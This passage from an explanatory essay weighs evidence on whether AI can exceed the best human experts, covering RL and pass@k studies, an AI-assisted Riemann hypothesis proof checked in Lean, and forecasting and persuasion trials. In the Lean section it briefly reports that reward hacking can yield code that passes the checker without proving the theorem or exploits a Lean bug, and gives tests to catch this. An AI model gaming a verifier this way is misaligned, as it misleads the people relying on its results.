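where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. With one correct attempt in four, half of the possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50 per cent. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

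Suppose half the problems in a test are fairly easy and half are hard, and RL has the effects shown here.

| | Chance on an easier problem | Chance on a harder problem | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96.2% |
| **After RL** | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

On a single attempt, the trained model solves almost four times as many problems as the base model. With 256 attempts per problem, both models solve every easier problem, but the base model also solves 92 per cent of the harder ones, because a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt usually produces at least one success. RL has made this model more useful for most purposes but has removed its rare successes on the harder half of the problems.

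Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. In one experiment, they trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones. The table gives the scores in per cent.

| | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
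|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| **After 150 steps** | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| **After 300 steps** | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| **After 450 steps** | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach, but does not extend its reasoning beyond the base model's. In one comparison, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 contest at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. A model trained instead on a stronger model's worked solutions beat its base model at every k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. The work was a best-paper runner-up at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference.

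The evidence that RL failed to widen the range of problems the model can solve is stronger than the evidence that RL narrowed it. After 150 steps, the score on new problems with 256 attempts had fallen by only 0.8 points, and three of the six RL algorithms tested ended up slightly above the base model. Most of the drop came later, when single-attempt scores were still rising quickly on the training problems but had almost stopped improving on new ones. By then the model was probably learning the specifics of the 2,000 training problems, and more varied problems might have prevented some of the drop.

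### Lucky guesses

Every answer in the AIME contest is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has about a 64 per cent chance of hitting the right answer to a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. If it could narrow the possibilities to 50, it would be almost certain to succeed within 256 attempts. A model can therefore get a high pass@k at large k by varying its guesses, and a model that reasons better can score lower because it keeps returning to one line of reasoning.

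Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that the models were guessing. They read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. The researchers found the same pattern in programming, where it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain everything, but the hand-checked sample is tiny.

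Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning on a larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same formula but counts an attempt as correct only if the answer and the reasoning are right. They compared a base model with 32 billion weights with its RL-trained version, and had a smaller model judge each solution several times. The base model caught up as usual on the ordinary measure, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the stricter one for AIME 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The 2025 contest is the better test because it took place after the base model's training data ended.

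The trained model did not have this lead on every test. The differences were small on easier mathematics, and the trained model did no better on Minerva, which has many physics questions. The result also depends on the judge, a model with 8 billion weights that was trained on a reasoning model's solutions. It may be biased toward the full, explicit style that RL encourages and reject a base model's sketchy but sound argument. Wen and colleagues confirmed some of its judgments by hand, but they acknowledge that it makes mistakes.

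They also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 per cent of the time, unsound reasoning does so 10 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent of attempts use sound reasoning. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, the average reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. Sound attempts average 0.56 above this and unsound ones 0.24 below, so training favours sound reasoning even though the verifier checks only the answer. This explains why sound reasoning becomes more common, but not how a model could discover a method it had never used.

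### What counts as already there?

A language model gives every token some probability, so every possible solution is, in a sense, already in the base model. Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct proof, so they consider only numbers of attempts that a laboratory could practically run.

Within those limits, making existing choices more likely can still produce a new ability in practice. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps. A model that gets each step right half the time will succeed about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 97 per cent per step, it will succeed more than half the time. Similarly, the untrained AlphaGo Zero gave some probability to every legal move, but it could not yet play Go well.

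In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, though, the trained models rarely solved problems that their base models had failed in every attempt, so RL can't often have had such a large effect there. The argument shows that adjusting probabilities could be enough to create an ability, but the data suggest that ordinary RL on familiar mathematics usually doesn't adjust them enough to do so.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined which choices RL changes by comparing a base model with 4 billion weights with its RL-trained version on 120 AIME problems. The trained model was again well ahead on one attempt (19.8 per cent against 10.3), but the two were level at 256 attempts (61.4 against 61.6). The researchers then let the base model write the solutions but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two models' first choices differed. Replacing only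 about 4 per cent of tokens recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain on a single attempt.

Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35 per cent of the gain. But forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed places, to imitate the trained model's pauses for checking, cut its score from 10 to 4.5 per cent. The trained model had evidently learned something about when to pause, and it also made many small changes of wording that no simple rule captured. A few changes also had large effects on the text that followed, since the mixed solutions were almost twice as long as the base model's own.

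At 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5 per cent of problems, more than the trained model. It also solved more than the base model, but that difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that RL created new lines of reasoning, but their result suggests that a model can gain accuracy without losing so much variety. The trained model's score at 256 attempts therefore understates the value of what it learned.

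### Combining old skills into new ones

Researchers can define a new skill more precisely if they invent the task. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model functions that transform strings of letters and tested whether it could apply one function to the result of another. For example, if g doubles every letter and f reverses a string, g turns "ab" into "aabb" and f turns that into "bbaa". A model might know both functions and still fail to apply f to the result of g.

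The model learned to combine functions when it practised simple combinations with RL, but not when it practised the functions separately. It could then handle more complex combinations, and the skill carried over to a different task for which it had learned only the separate parts. According to Yuan and colleagues, ordinary next-token training on the same data produced neither result. They argue that the pass@k curves of the base and RL-trained models meet mainly on tasks where the base model already does well, which leaves little room for RL to extend what it can do.

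This is good evidence that RL can teach a model to use what it learned in earlier training in a new way. It also fits some apparently negative results. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills often brought accuracy on those skills above 69 per cent, but the models had not practised combining them and almost always failed at problems that required two together. Similarly, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

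A result in *Select and Improve* (2026) conflicts more directly with Yuan's. The paper used chains of small arithmetic problems in which each answer feeds into the next. RL on chains of three to five parts worked well if the model had already seen worked examples with two parts. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. The results may differ because RL started with problems of different difficulty. Yuan and colleagues found that simple combinations were enough for the skill to start developing, while a model that starts with longer chains may never complete one and so never earn a reward.

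### Longer training and unfamiliar problems

ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, suggested that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few subjects. It reported that longer training widened a model's range on tasks where the model had been weak, such as puzzles built from letter shapes. Wen and colleagues note that ProRL also acknowledged losses in pass@k, so longer training does not always widen the range.

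How much of a subject a model saw in pretraining may matter more. Cheng and colleagues' base model caught up with its RL-trained version in contest mathematics but not on logic puzzles. MBZUAI's *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning* (2025) reports that on one such puzzle, the trained model with 7 billion weights stopped improving after 32 attempts, while the one with 32 billion was still improving at 256. A base model that has seen millions of algebra problems may already know most of the methods RL could discover, which would explain why so many experiments on mathematics find that RL adds nothing new.

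*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) went further, using a task that no model could have seen. The researchers started from Manufactoria, an old computer game about building factories that sort robots by coloured markings, and invented a new programming language and new puzzles. In one family of puzzles, the program had to accept only robots whose markings contained a given sequence of colours. A model with 4 billion weights tried each of 100 test puzzles 128 times and never succeeded. If those 12,800 attempts were independent, its true success rate was very probably below one in 4,000.

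Ordinary RL made no progress because the model never earned a reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program handled correctly. The model improved at first but soon stalled, producing almost no complete solutions. When they went back to rewarding only complete solutions, its success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly until it solved the whole family of problems. Training with partial credit had improved the model enough for it to find a few complete solutions by chance, which RL could then reinforce.

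This is the strongest published evidence cited here against the claim that RL can only bring out what a model can already do. The new ability had limits, though. In related tests with simulated bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of what they had practised, but they did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* also found accuracy near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

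### How much can one reward teach?

A reward that says only "right" or "wrong" carries very little information. If a model succeeds with probability p, each reward carries on average

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is largest, at one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1 per cent it is about 0.08 bits, and at one in a thousand about 0.01. An attempt may be 10,000 tokens long, and the reward doesn't indicate which of them mattered. In the simplest methods, every token in a successful attempt becomes more likely, including any mistakes that happened to do no harm.

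A worked solution provides much more information than a reward. If a solution has 10,000 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of one half, the solution carries 10,000 bits, over 100,000 times as much as a pass or fail on a problem the model solves 1 per cent of the time. Much of this information is about wording, whereas a reward only carries information about success. A model trained on worked solutions may therefore pick up their phrasing, such as writing "hmm" in an email.

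AlphaGo Zero largely avoided this problem. Self-play kept its win rate near one half, where results are most informative, and the search gave the network a better move to learn from at every turn. Language models usually have neither advantage. If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, all eight attempts in a group will fail 92 per cent of the time, and under common training methods the model then learns nothing from the verifier's rewards. This happens most often on the problems that could extend the model's abilities the most.

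In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this with a little imitation. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model barely solved or narrowly failed to solve in 256 attempts, and trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them. They then used RL on a range of problems chosen to suit the model's current ability. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. This suggests that a few examples can bring many more problems within reach of RL. It is not evidence that RL alone can go beyond every available example, because some of the new ability presumably came from the teacher.

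Longer tasks require more computing per reward. If an attempt takes eight hours and one in a hundred succeeds, each success takes about 800 hours of running time. Running the attempts in parallel saves time but not computing. Developers can reduce the computing needed by rewarding intermediate steps or starting with easier versions of the task, but they have to be able to recognize progress. They can count the tests a program passes, but for a research project that nobody has completed before, they may have no reliable way to tell whether the first month of work was useful.

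## Where have AI systems already passed the best people?

AI systems passed the best people at chess and Go years ago, and language models have helped solve mathematical problems that no mathematician had solved. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and credited Anthropic's model Claude with crucial steps. In several other fields, AI systems have passed only typical people or a sample of experts, which is a lower standard. The first four rows of the table come from AI Impacts (2020), a research group that compiled histories of progress at particular tasks.

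| Task | Human yardstick | How people checked | Reported by | Past the best people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chess** | Highest-rated player on record | Games | AI Impacts | Yes |
| **Go** | Top professionals | Games | AI Impacts | Yes |
| **StarCraft**, a war game | Strong professionals | Games | AI Impacts | About level in 2020 |
| **Classifying photographs** | A trained person | Labelled photographs | AI Impacts | Level with a trained person |
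| **Guessing the next token** | 60 participants | Same task for both | Shlegeris and colleagues | Past all 60 |
| **Picking out real neuroscience results** | 171 experts | Same test for both | Luo and colleagues | Past the average expert |
| **Learning the ARC-AGI-3 games** | Median player who finished | Unpublished games | ARC Prize | Past the median player |
| **Navier–Stokes problem, with an outside force** | No earlier solution | Formal verification | OpenAI | Probably |
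| **722 mathematics manuscripts** | Earlier work by mathematicians | Lean code for about 45 per cent | OpenAI | Probably, in many cases |
| **Riemann hypothesis** | 167 years of attempts | Several independent proof checkers | Lean and Mathlib communities | Yes, with a mathematician's guidance |

### From beginner to champion

The gap between a beginner and a champion is so wide in most games that programs took decades to cross it. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, the highest on record. These are Elo ratings, which predict the share of points a player will take from an opponent:

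E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's lead in rating. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 91 per cent, and the human range is more than five times as wide as that. Programs took about 49 years to cross it, gaining an average of 42 points a year.

Go programs took over 30 years to cross the range of human performance, reaching the top in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) reports that StarCraft programs took about 21 years to go from beginner to strong professional level. Image classifiers took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

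Progress did not stall at the top of the human range in any of the three games. Chess programs improved fairly steadily through the whole range and kept improving for about 11 more years, up to the best performance known when AI Impacts wrote. Go programs improved gradually until AlphaGo's sudden leap, and AlphaGo Zero soon far surpassed AlphaGo. If improving beyond expert level were especially hard for machines, progress should have slowed there in at least one of these games.

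But we can't tell from these histories which fields will come next. All three are games, which are much easier to simulate and score than most real tasks. AI Impacts also chose tasks at which machines had already reached a high level, and a task where progress stalled halfway would have no crossing time.

### Hundreds of new results in mathematics

The mathematical results of 2026 are more relevant to the dispute, because they came from language models and nobody knew the proofs beforehand. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* dates the first of these results to 20 May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points.

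In September, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that OpenAI's agents resolved a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Understanding AI counts this as solving the prize problem, while ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* says it helped solve part of the problem. Kelly and colleagues, who work for an OpenAI competitor, call it formally verified progress. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result.

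OpenAI then released 722 mathematics manuscripts in October. About 45 per cent came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems with proofs that a computer can check. One part of the software translates each proof into very small logical steps, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the rules.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) why AI-generated Lean code needs further tests. Reward hacking may produce code that passes the checker without proving the theorem, and Lean has had at least one bug that could make it accept a false proof. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* summarises his tests as four questions: whether the theorem in the file is the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly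 that theorem, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean.

In mid-November, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet applied these tests systematically to OpenAI's manuscripts. About 400 had no Lean code, so readers had to check those by hand. Three manuscripts had already been retracted because of a sign error. Many of the results are probably correct, but nobody knows how many.

On 6 October, OpenAI also announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see it proved in his lifetime, and that the proof used many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together (*AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*).

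### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s where the sum itself has no finite value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2.

The zeros determine how far the number of primes below x can differ from the standard estimate. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error is at most about √x, ignoring a slowly growing factor, or about a million when x is a trillion. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis gives only a bound of x^θ for some θ below 1. If θ were 3/4, the error for the same x could be as large as a billion.

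Alpöge's proof builds on one that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler setting. To count certain points, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times at each of them. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero m times at each of N points, N can't be more than D/m. Repeated zeros are easy to detect with calculus, because the derivative is zero there too, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge instead uses a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another.

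He released only the Lean code, about 17 million lines, instead of a conventional paper, because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Understanding AI.

Checkers could still answer Buzzard's four questions within days. They could tell that the theorem was the intended one because the code uses a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had described that definition a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so Alpöge could not have quietly substituted an easier statement.

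Andrew Sutherland of MIT reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separate tool confirmed that the theorems matched the intended statements. Sutherland ran his checks with Anthropic's own Claude Code, but the proof checkers are conventional programs that anyone can run. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks separately and found no errors.

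To guard against a fault in Lean, people checked the proof with several kernels written in different programming languages. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of these kernels have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities announced on 21 November that they had "full confidence" in the result. By contrast, when Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres in 1998, twelve referees spent four years on the proof and were only 99 per cent certain of it. Hales's project to check the proof by computer took another eleven years.

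Mathematicians widely accept that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet. TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* reports that James Maynard, a leading number theorist, distinguished proving a theorem from explaining why it is true. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that the institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance before it considers awarding the prize.

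Some related claims have less support. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the checkers also confirmed a generalised version of the hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions, which are close relatives of the zeta function. Alpöge expects his method to prove an even broader version but has not released a proof. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic has proved that VP is not equal to VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, but does not say who has checked the proof.

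### How much did Alpöge contribute?

Alpöge chose the direction. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his note, in which he describes combining two ideas from a simplified problem and guiding the work towards the right analogue for the real one. He says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His main example is Claude's suggestion to use a chain of about √X theta lifts for a sum with X terms, or a million lifts for a trillion terms.

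This is one participant's account. He works for the company that sells Claude, and the company had listed its shares the day before. But he also admits that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", so he is very unlikely to have supplied those arguments himself. The work took the two of them about six weeks.

It is harder to know whether Claude needed him. A less able mathematician might never have found the right starting point, and nobody has reported giving Claude the same problem without an expert's help. The result is therefore good evidence that a model and an expert together can go beyond what experts had managed without AI, but weaker evidence about what the model can do alone.

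People may also have been closer to a proof than the 167 years suggest. Months before Claude's proof, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a draft proof of more than 900 pages with other mathematicians, written without AI. He says it is far from ready and has problems. If he can repair it, Claude will have beaten the best people to a proof by months, which is impressive but much less so than proving something people could not.

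A company that tries thousands of problems and announces only its successes might be finding the ones that happen to suit machines. This is a fair worry about the October manuscripts, because we can learn little from their number without knowing how many problems the models attempted. It is less of a worry for the Riemann hypothesis, because, as Yudkowsky points out, people had named it in advance as a sign of very advanced AI. A proof also seemed out of reach. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and a week before the announcement the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was still 2035.

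### Computer security

Security is another field where a machine can often check whether an attempt worked. In early December, Mowshowitz reported that three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency, had issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cyber security. Eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum codes, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Mowshowitz connected the news with AI but was waiting for clearer details. Officials and companies seem to take the advances seriously, but their warnings include no comparison between AI and the best human codebreakers, so security is not in the table.

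### Are these feats of search rather than understanding?

Some of these results took an enormous amount of computing. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, according to Mynet's *Türk matematikçi Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann hipotezini çözdüğünü duyurdu*, and ENTER.CO gives a reported cost of $15 million. That is 880,000 hours of agent time, or about a hundred years without a break, and a good mathematician might also have solved the problem with that much time.

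But speed can't be the whole explanation. If a proof takes 100 steps, with ten plausible choices at each, there are 10^100 possible sequences, far more than any number of agents could try. To find the right one, a system has to recognise promising lines of argument long before it reaches the end, and that ability is a large part of what people mean by understanding mathematics.

People have also learned from Go programs. The essayist Henrik Karlsson describes how Go players became more creative after the release of Leela Zero, a free program, when they could use tools that showed how it chose its moves. Studying a program's moves doesn't give a player its speed, so the program must have found ideas about Go that people could use themselves.

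It is too early to say whether the Riemann proof also contains such ideas. Tao said in March that mathematicians value the problem partly because they expect a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection. Keating's first impression was that the proof is quite different from OpenAI's work on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but the proof's length has made it hard to say more.

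The proof's length suggests a weakness. Within days, Anthropic's Luke Sernau and some colleagues used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to about 76,000. According to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, the final argument needed only 6.6 per cent of the original code, and most of the rest built up background mathematics that Lean's library lacked. Some of that background was unnecessary, and the shorter version replaces one large part with a different argument. A mathematician who understood the proof well would probably not have included so much unnecessary material. Mollick's research paper had the same fault. However, Claude wrote all the code for the shorter version under human direction, so it could find a far shorter proof when asked. No mathematician has yet read even that version from beginning to end.

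Whether Claude understands the proof makes little difference to the argument about a ceiling, since a proof is valid however it was found. If AI could not surpass human experts in any field, neither the game results nor the Riemann proof would have been possible. Whether Claude understands it matters more for the question of transfer, because a system that succeeds by testing many ideas against a perfect checker may do much worse where no such checker exists.

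### Work that no program can check

Lean was also essential for convincing people that the result was correct. A model might produce 250,000 pages of correct legal argument or medical advice, but nobody could confirm in a day that it was correct, and few people would act on it. Superhuman ability in fields like law and medicine might therefore be hard to demonstrate.

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates compares the proof to "Move 37", AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol. Yates thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. Mowshowitz goes further, writing that human performance "is not the ceiling, almost anywhere". Understanding AI more cautiously suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan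 a wedding. The results so far are compatible with either view, because nearly all the clear victories over the best people are in games and mathematics.

Mathematicians may be among the first to find out which is right, because their work includes a lot that Lean can't check, such as deciding which questions are worth asking and inventing theories that others will want to use. Mowshowitz says one of OpenAI's papers may already contain some theory-building of this kind, but critics dispute how original it is because they think it should have cited earlier work.

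## What could still hold AI near human level?

The best-supported limits apply to particular kinds of work. In some tasks, results depend so much on chance that a machine could do little better than skilled people. In others, each trial takes so long that a machine can't practise much more than people do. The evidence for a general slowdown is weaker. Developers may eventually run short of text or money, but models were still improving fast in late 2026, and one analysis that found a plateau in the data has not held up.

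### Tasks with little room for improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few real tasks in which human limitations matter as much as they do in chess. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest, and they quote and defend both predictions in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

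The argument about forecasting is easiest to see with the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast. If someone gives an event a probability q, the score is (1 − q)² if it happens and q² if it doesn't, so lower is better. For events whose true chance is p, the average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term disappears when the forecast is exactly right, but the first remains. If the true chance is 70 per cent, a perfect forecaster averages 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Someone who always says 60 per cent averages 0.22, and someone who knows nothing and says 50 per cent averages 0.25. Even a superintelligence could therefore improve on the 60 per cent forecast by only 0.01.

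But the "true chance" depends on what a forecaster can find out. Suppose closer research would show that two-thirds of these events have a 95 per cent chance of happening and the rest have a 20 per cent chance. The events still happen 70 per cent of the time overall, but a forecaster who can tell the two groups apart scores 0.085 on average, which is better than the limit of 0.21 because that limit applied only to people who hadn't done the research.

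AI systems are very good at this kind of research. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes AI's judgement as generally worse than people's, but says AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results from files published by Ethiopia's election board.

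Narayanan and Kapoor accept that better data can lower the limit. They argue that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit much from enormous amounts of computation, so trained teams with fairly simple tools can be nearly as accurate as possible.

### AI against the best forecasters

AI systems have caught up with very good forecasters but haven't clearly overtaken them. In spring 2026, Metaculus, a forecasting site, compared a team of bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bots scored −1.25 (95 per cent interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20 in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

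A second comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), similarly found several systems statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. One system ranked slightly above them on questions from prediction markets. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

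On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. This suggests that strong AI forecasting is now cheap to build. It doesn't show that AI beats the best people, who may not have entered, and the questions covered only about four months.

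AI also remains weaker at some kinds of forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI now equals or beats the best people at ordinary questions, but that as of November experts still thought it worse than top superforecasters at conditional ones, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash.

The prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform people at forecasting has therefore held so far, since AI has only matched their accuracy. We would expect equal scores if people were already close to the limit and AI were leveling off there, but also, briefly, if AI were on its way past them.

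The prediction will be harder to test if people use AI themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise that human ability includes mastery of tools, including AI, so advances in AI can improve human performance too. They made this point to Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, who had argued that evolution never selected people for getting the best possible Brier score. It is a good reply to an argument about biology, but a team that may use the best AI forecaster can copy its forecasts, so by definition AI could hardly outperform the team. A fair test has to specify which tools people may use.

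### Persuasion in text

The persuasion results count more strongly against the idea that skilled people are close to the limit. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British policy questions by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues they expected to argue best and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

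The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. The researchers then let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still beat these debaters by 4.1 points.

The lead came mostly from speed. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were accurate.

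So AI surpassed the best human performance in text by doing something people can't do. Its advantage might be much smaller in a spoken conversation. The debaters averaged about 34 words a minute, including time to read and think. People speak several times faster than that, and an AI would gain nothing by speaking too fast to follow.

It is less clear whether these results refute the prediction, which was about people acting against their own interest. People can change their minds about a policy without doing that. Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to testing the prediction in an experiment where participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence. Donors lost money, but the amounts were tiny and many were probably glad to give.

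The effects also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

*ai is not normal technology*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, says the predictions about forecasting and persuasion have been falsified or soon will be. That is too strong for forecasting. The persuasion results undermine the general claim that AI has little room to improve on skilled people, but they don't settle whether AI is much better than those people at getting others to harm themselves.

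### When each trial takes a year

Buckman argued in Barber's survey that search takes machines past human level only where trials take little time or money and success is clear, as in chess. Where trials take more, a machine can run no more of them than people can, so it has to learn more from each one to surpass them.

Suppose, for example, that a team of wheat breeders takes one month to choose which varieties to cross and 11 months to grow and measure the offspring. It can plant hundreds of plots at once, but it can't use the results to choose the next crosses until after the harvest. If it needs ten rounds to produce a much better variety, the work takes ten years.

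An AI that made every choice instantly would save only ten months. If it also chose well enough to need only four rounds, it would finish in less than four years. It would be far better than any human breeder, but the leap would be much smaller than in Go. AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million games in three days, whereas farmers have had only about 10,000 harvests since agriculture began.

Buckman thought a machine couldn't learn more from each trial than an expert does, but there is now some evidence against this. GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as the median person to learn the ARC-AGI-3 games, though the people were not experts and the games are simple. In the neuroscience study, models were better than experts at picking out real results. A laboratory could use models like these to skip experiments whose results they can already guess.

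Forecasting also shows that developers can sometimes make slow feedback faster. A person who predicts an election has to wait for the result, and can't make a fresh prediction once they know who won. According to Hindustan Times, developers can give a bot a snapshot of past data, see what it predicts, change its instructions and repeat the test as often as they like. This works only if the underlying model hasn't learned the outcome from its training text.

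A wheat breeder can't do the same with a new variety, because nobody has a record of how it grew. She could use a simulation, but it would have to represent everything that matters about the plant, and learning what matters requires more harvests. I think this is the most convincing reason to expect AI's lead over people to stay modest in some experimental sciences for a long time. A system can still choose better experiments than any scientist, so this doesn't imply that AI will stop at human level.

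### Text, computing and money

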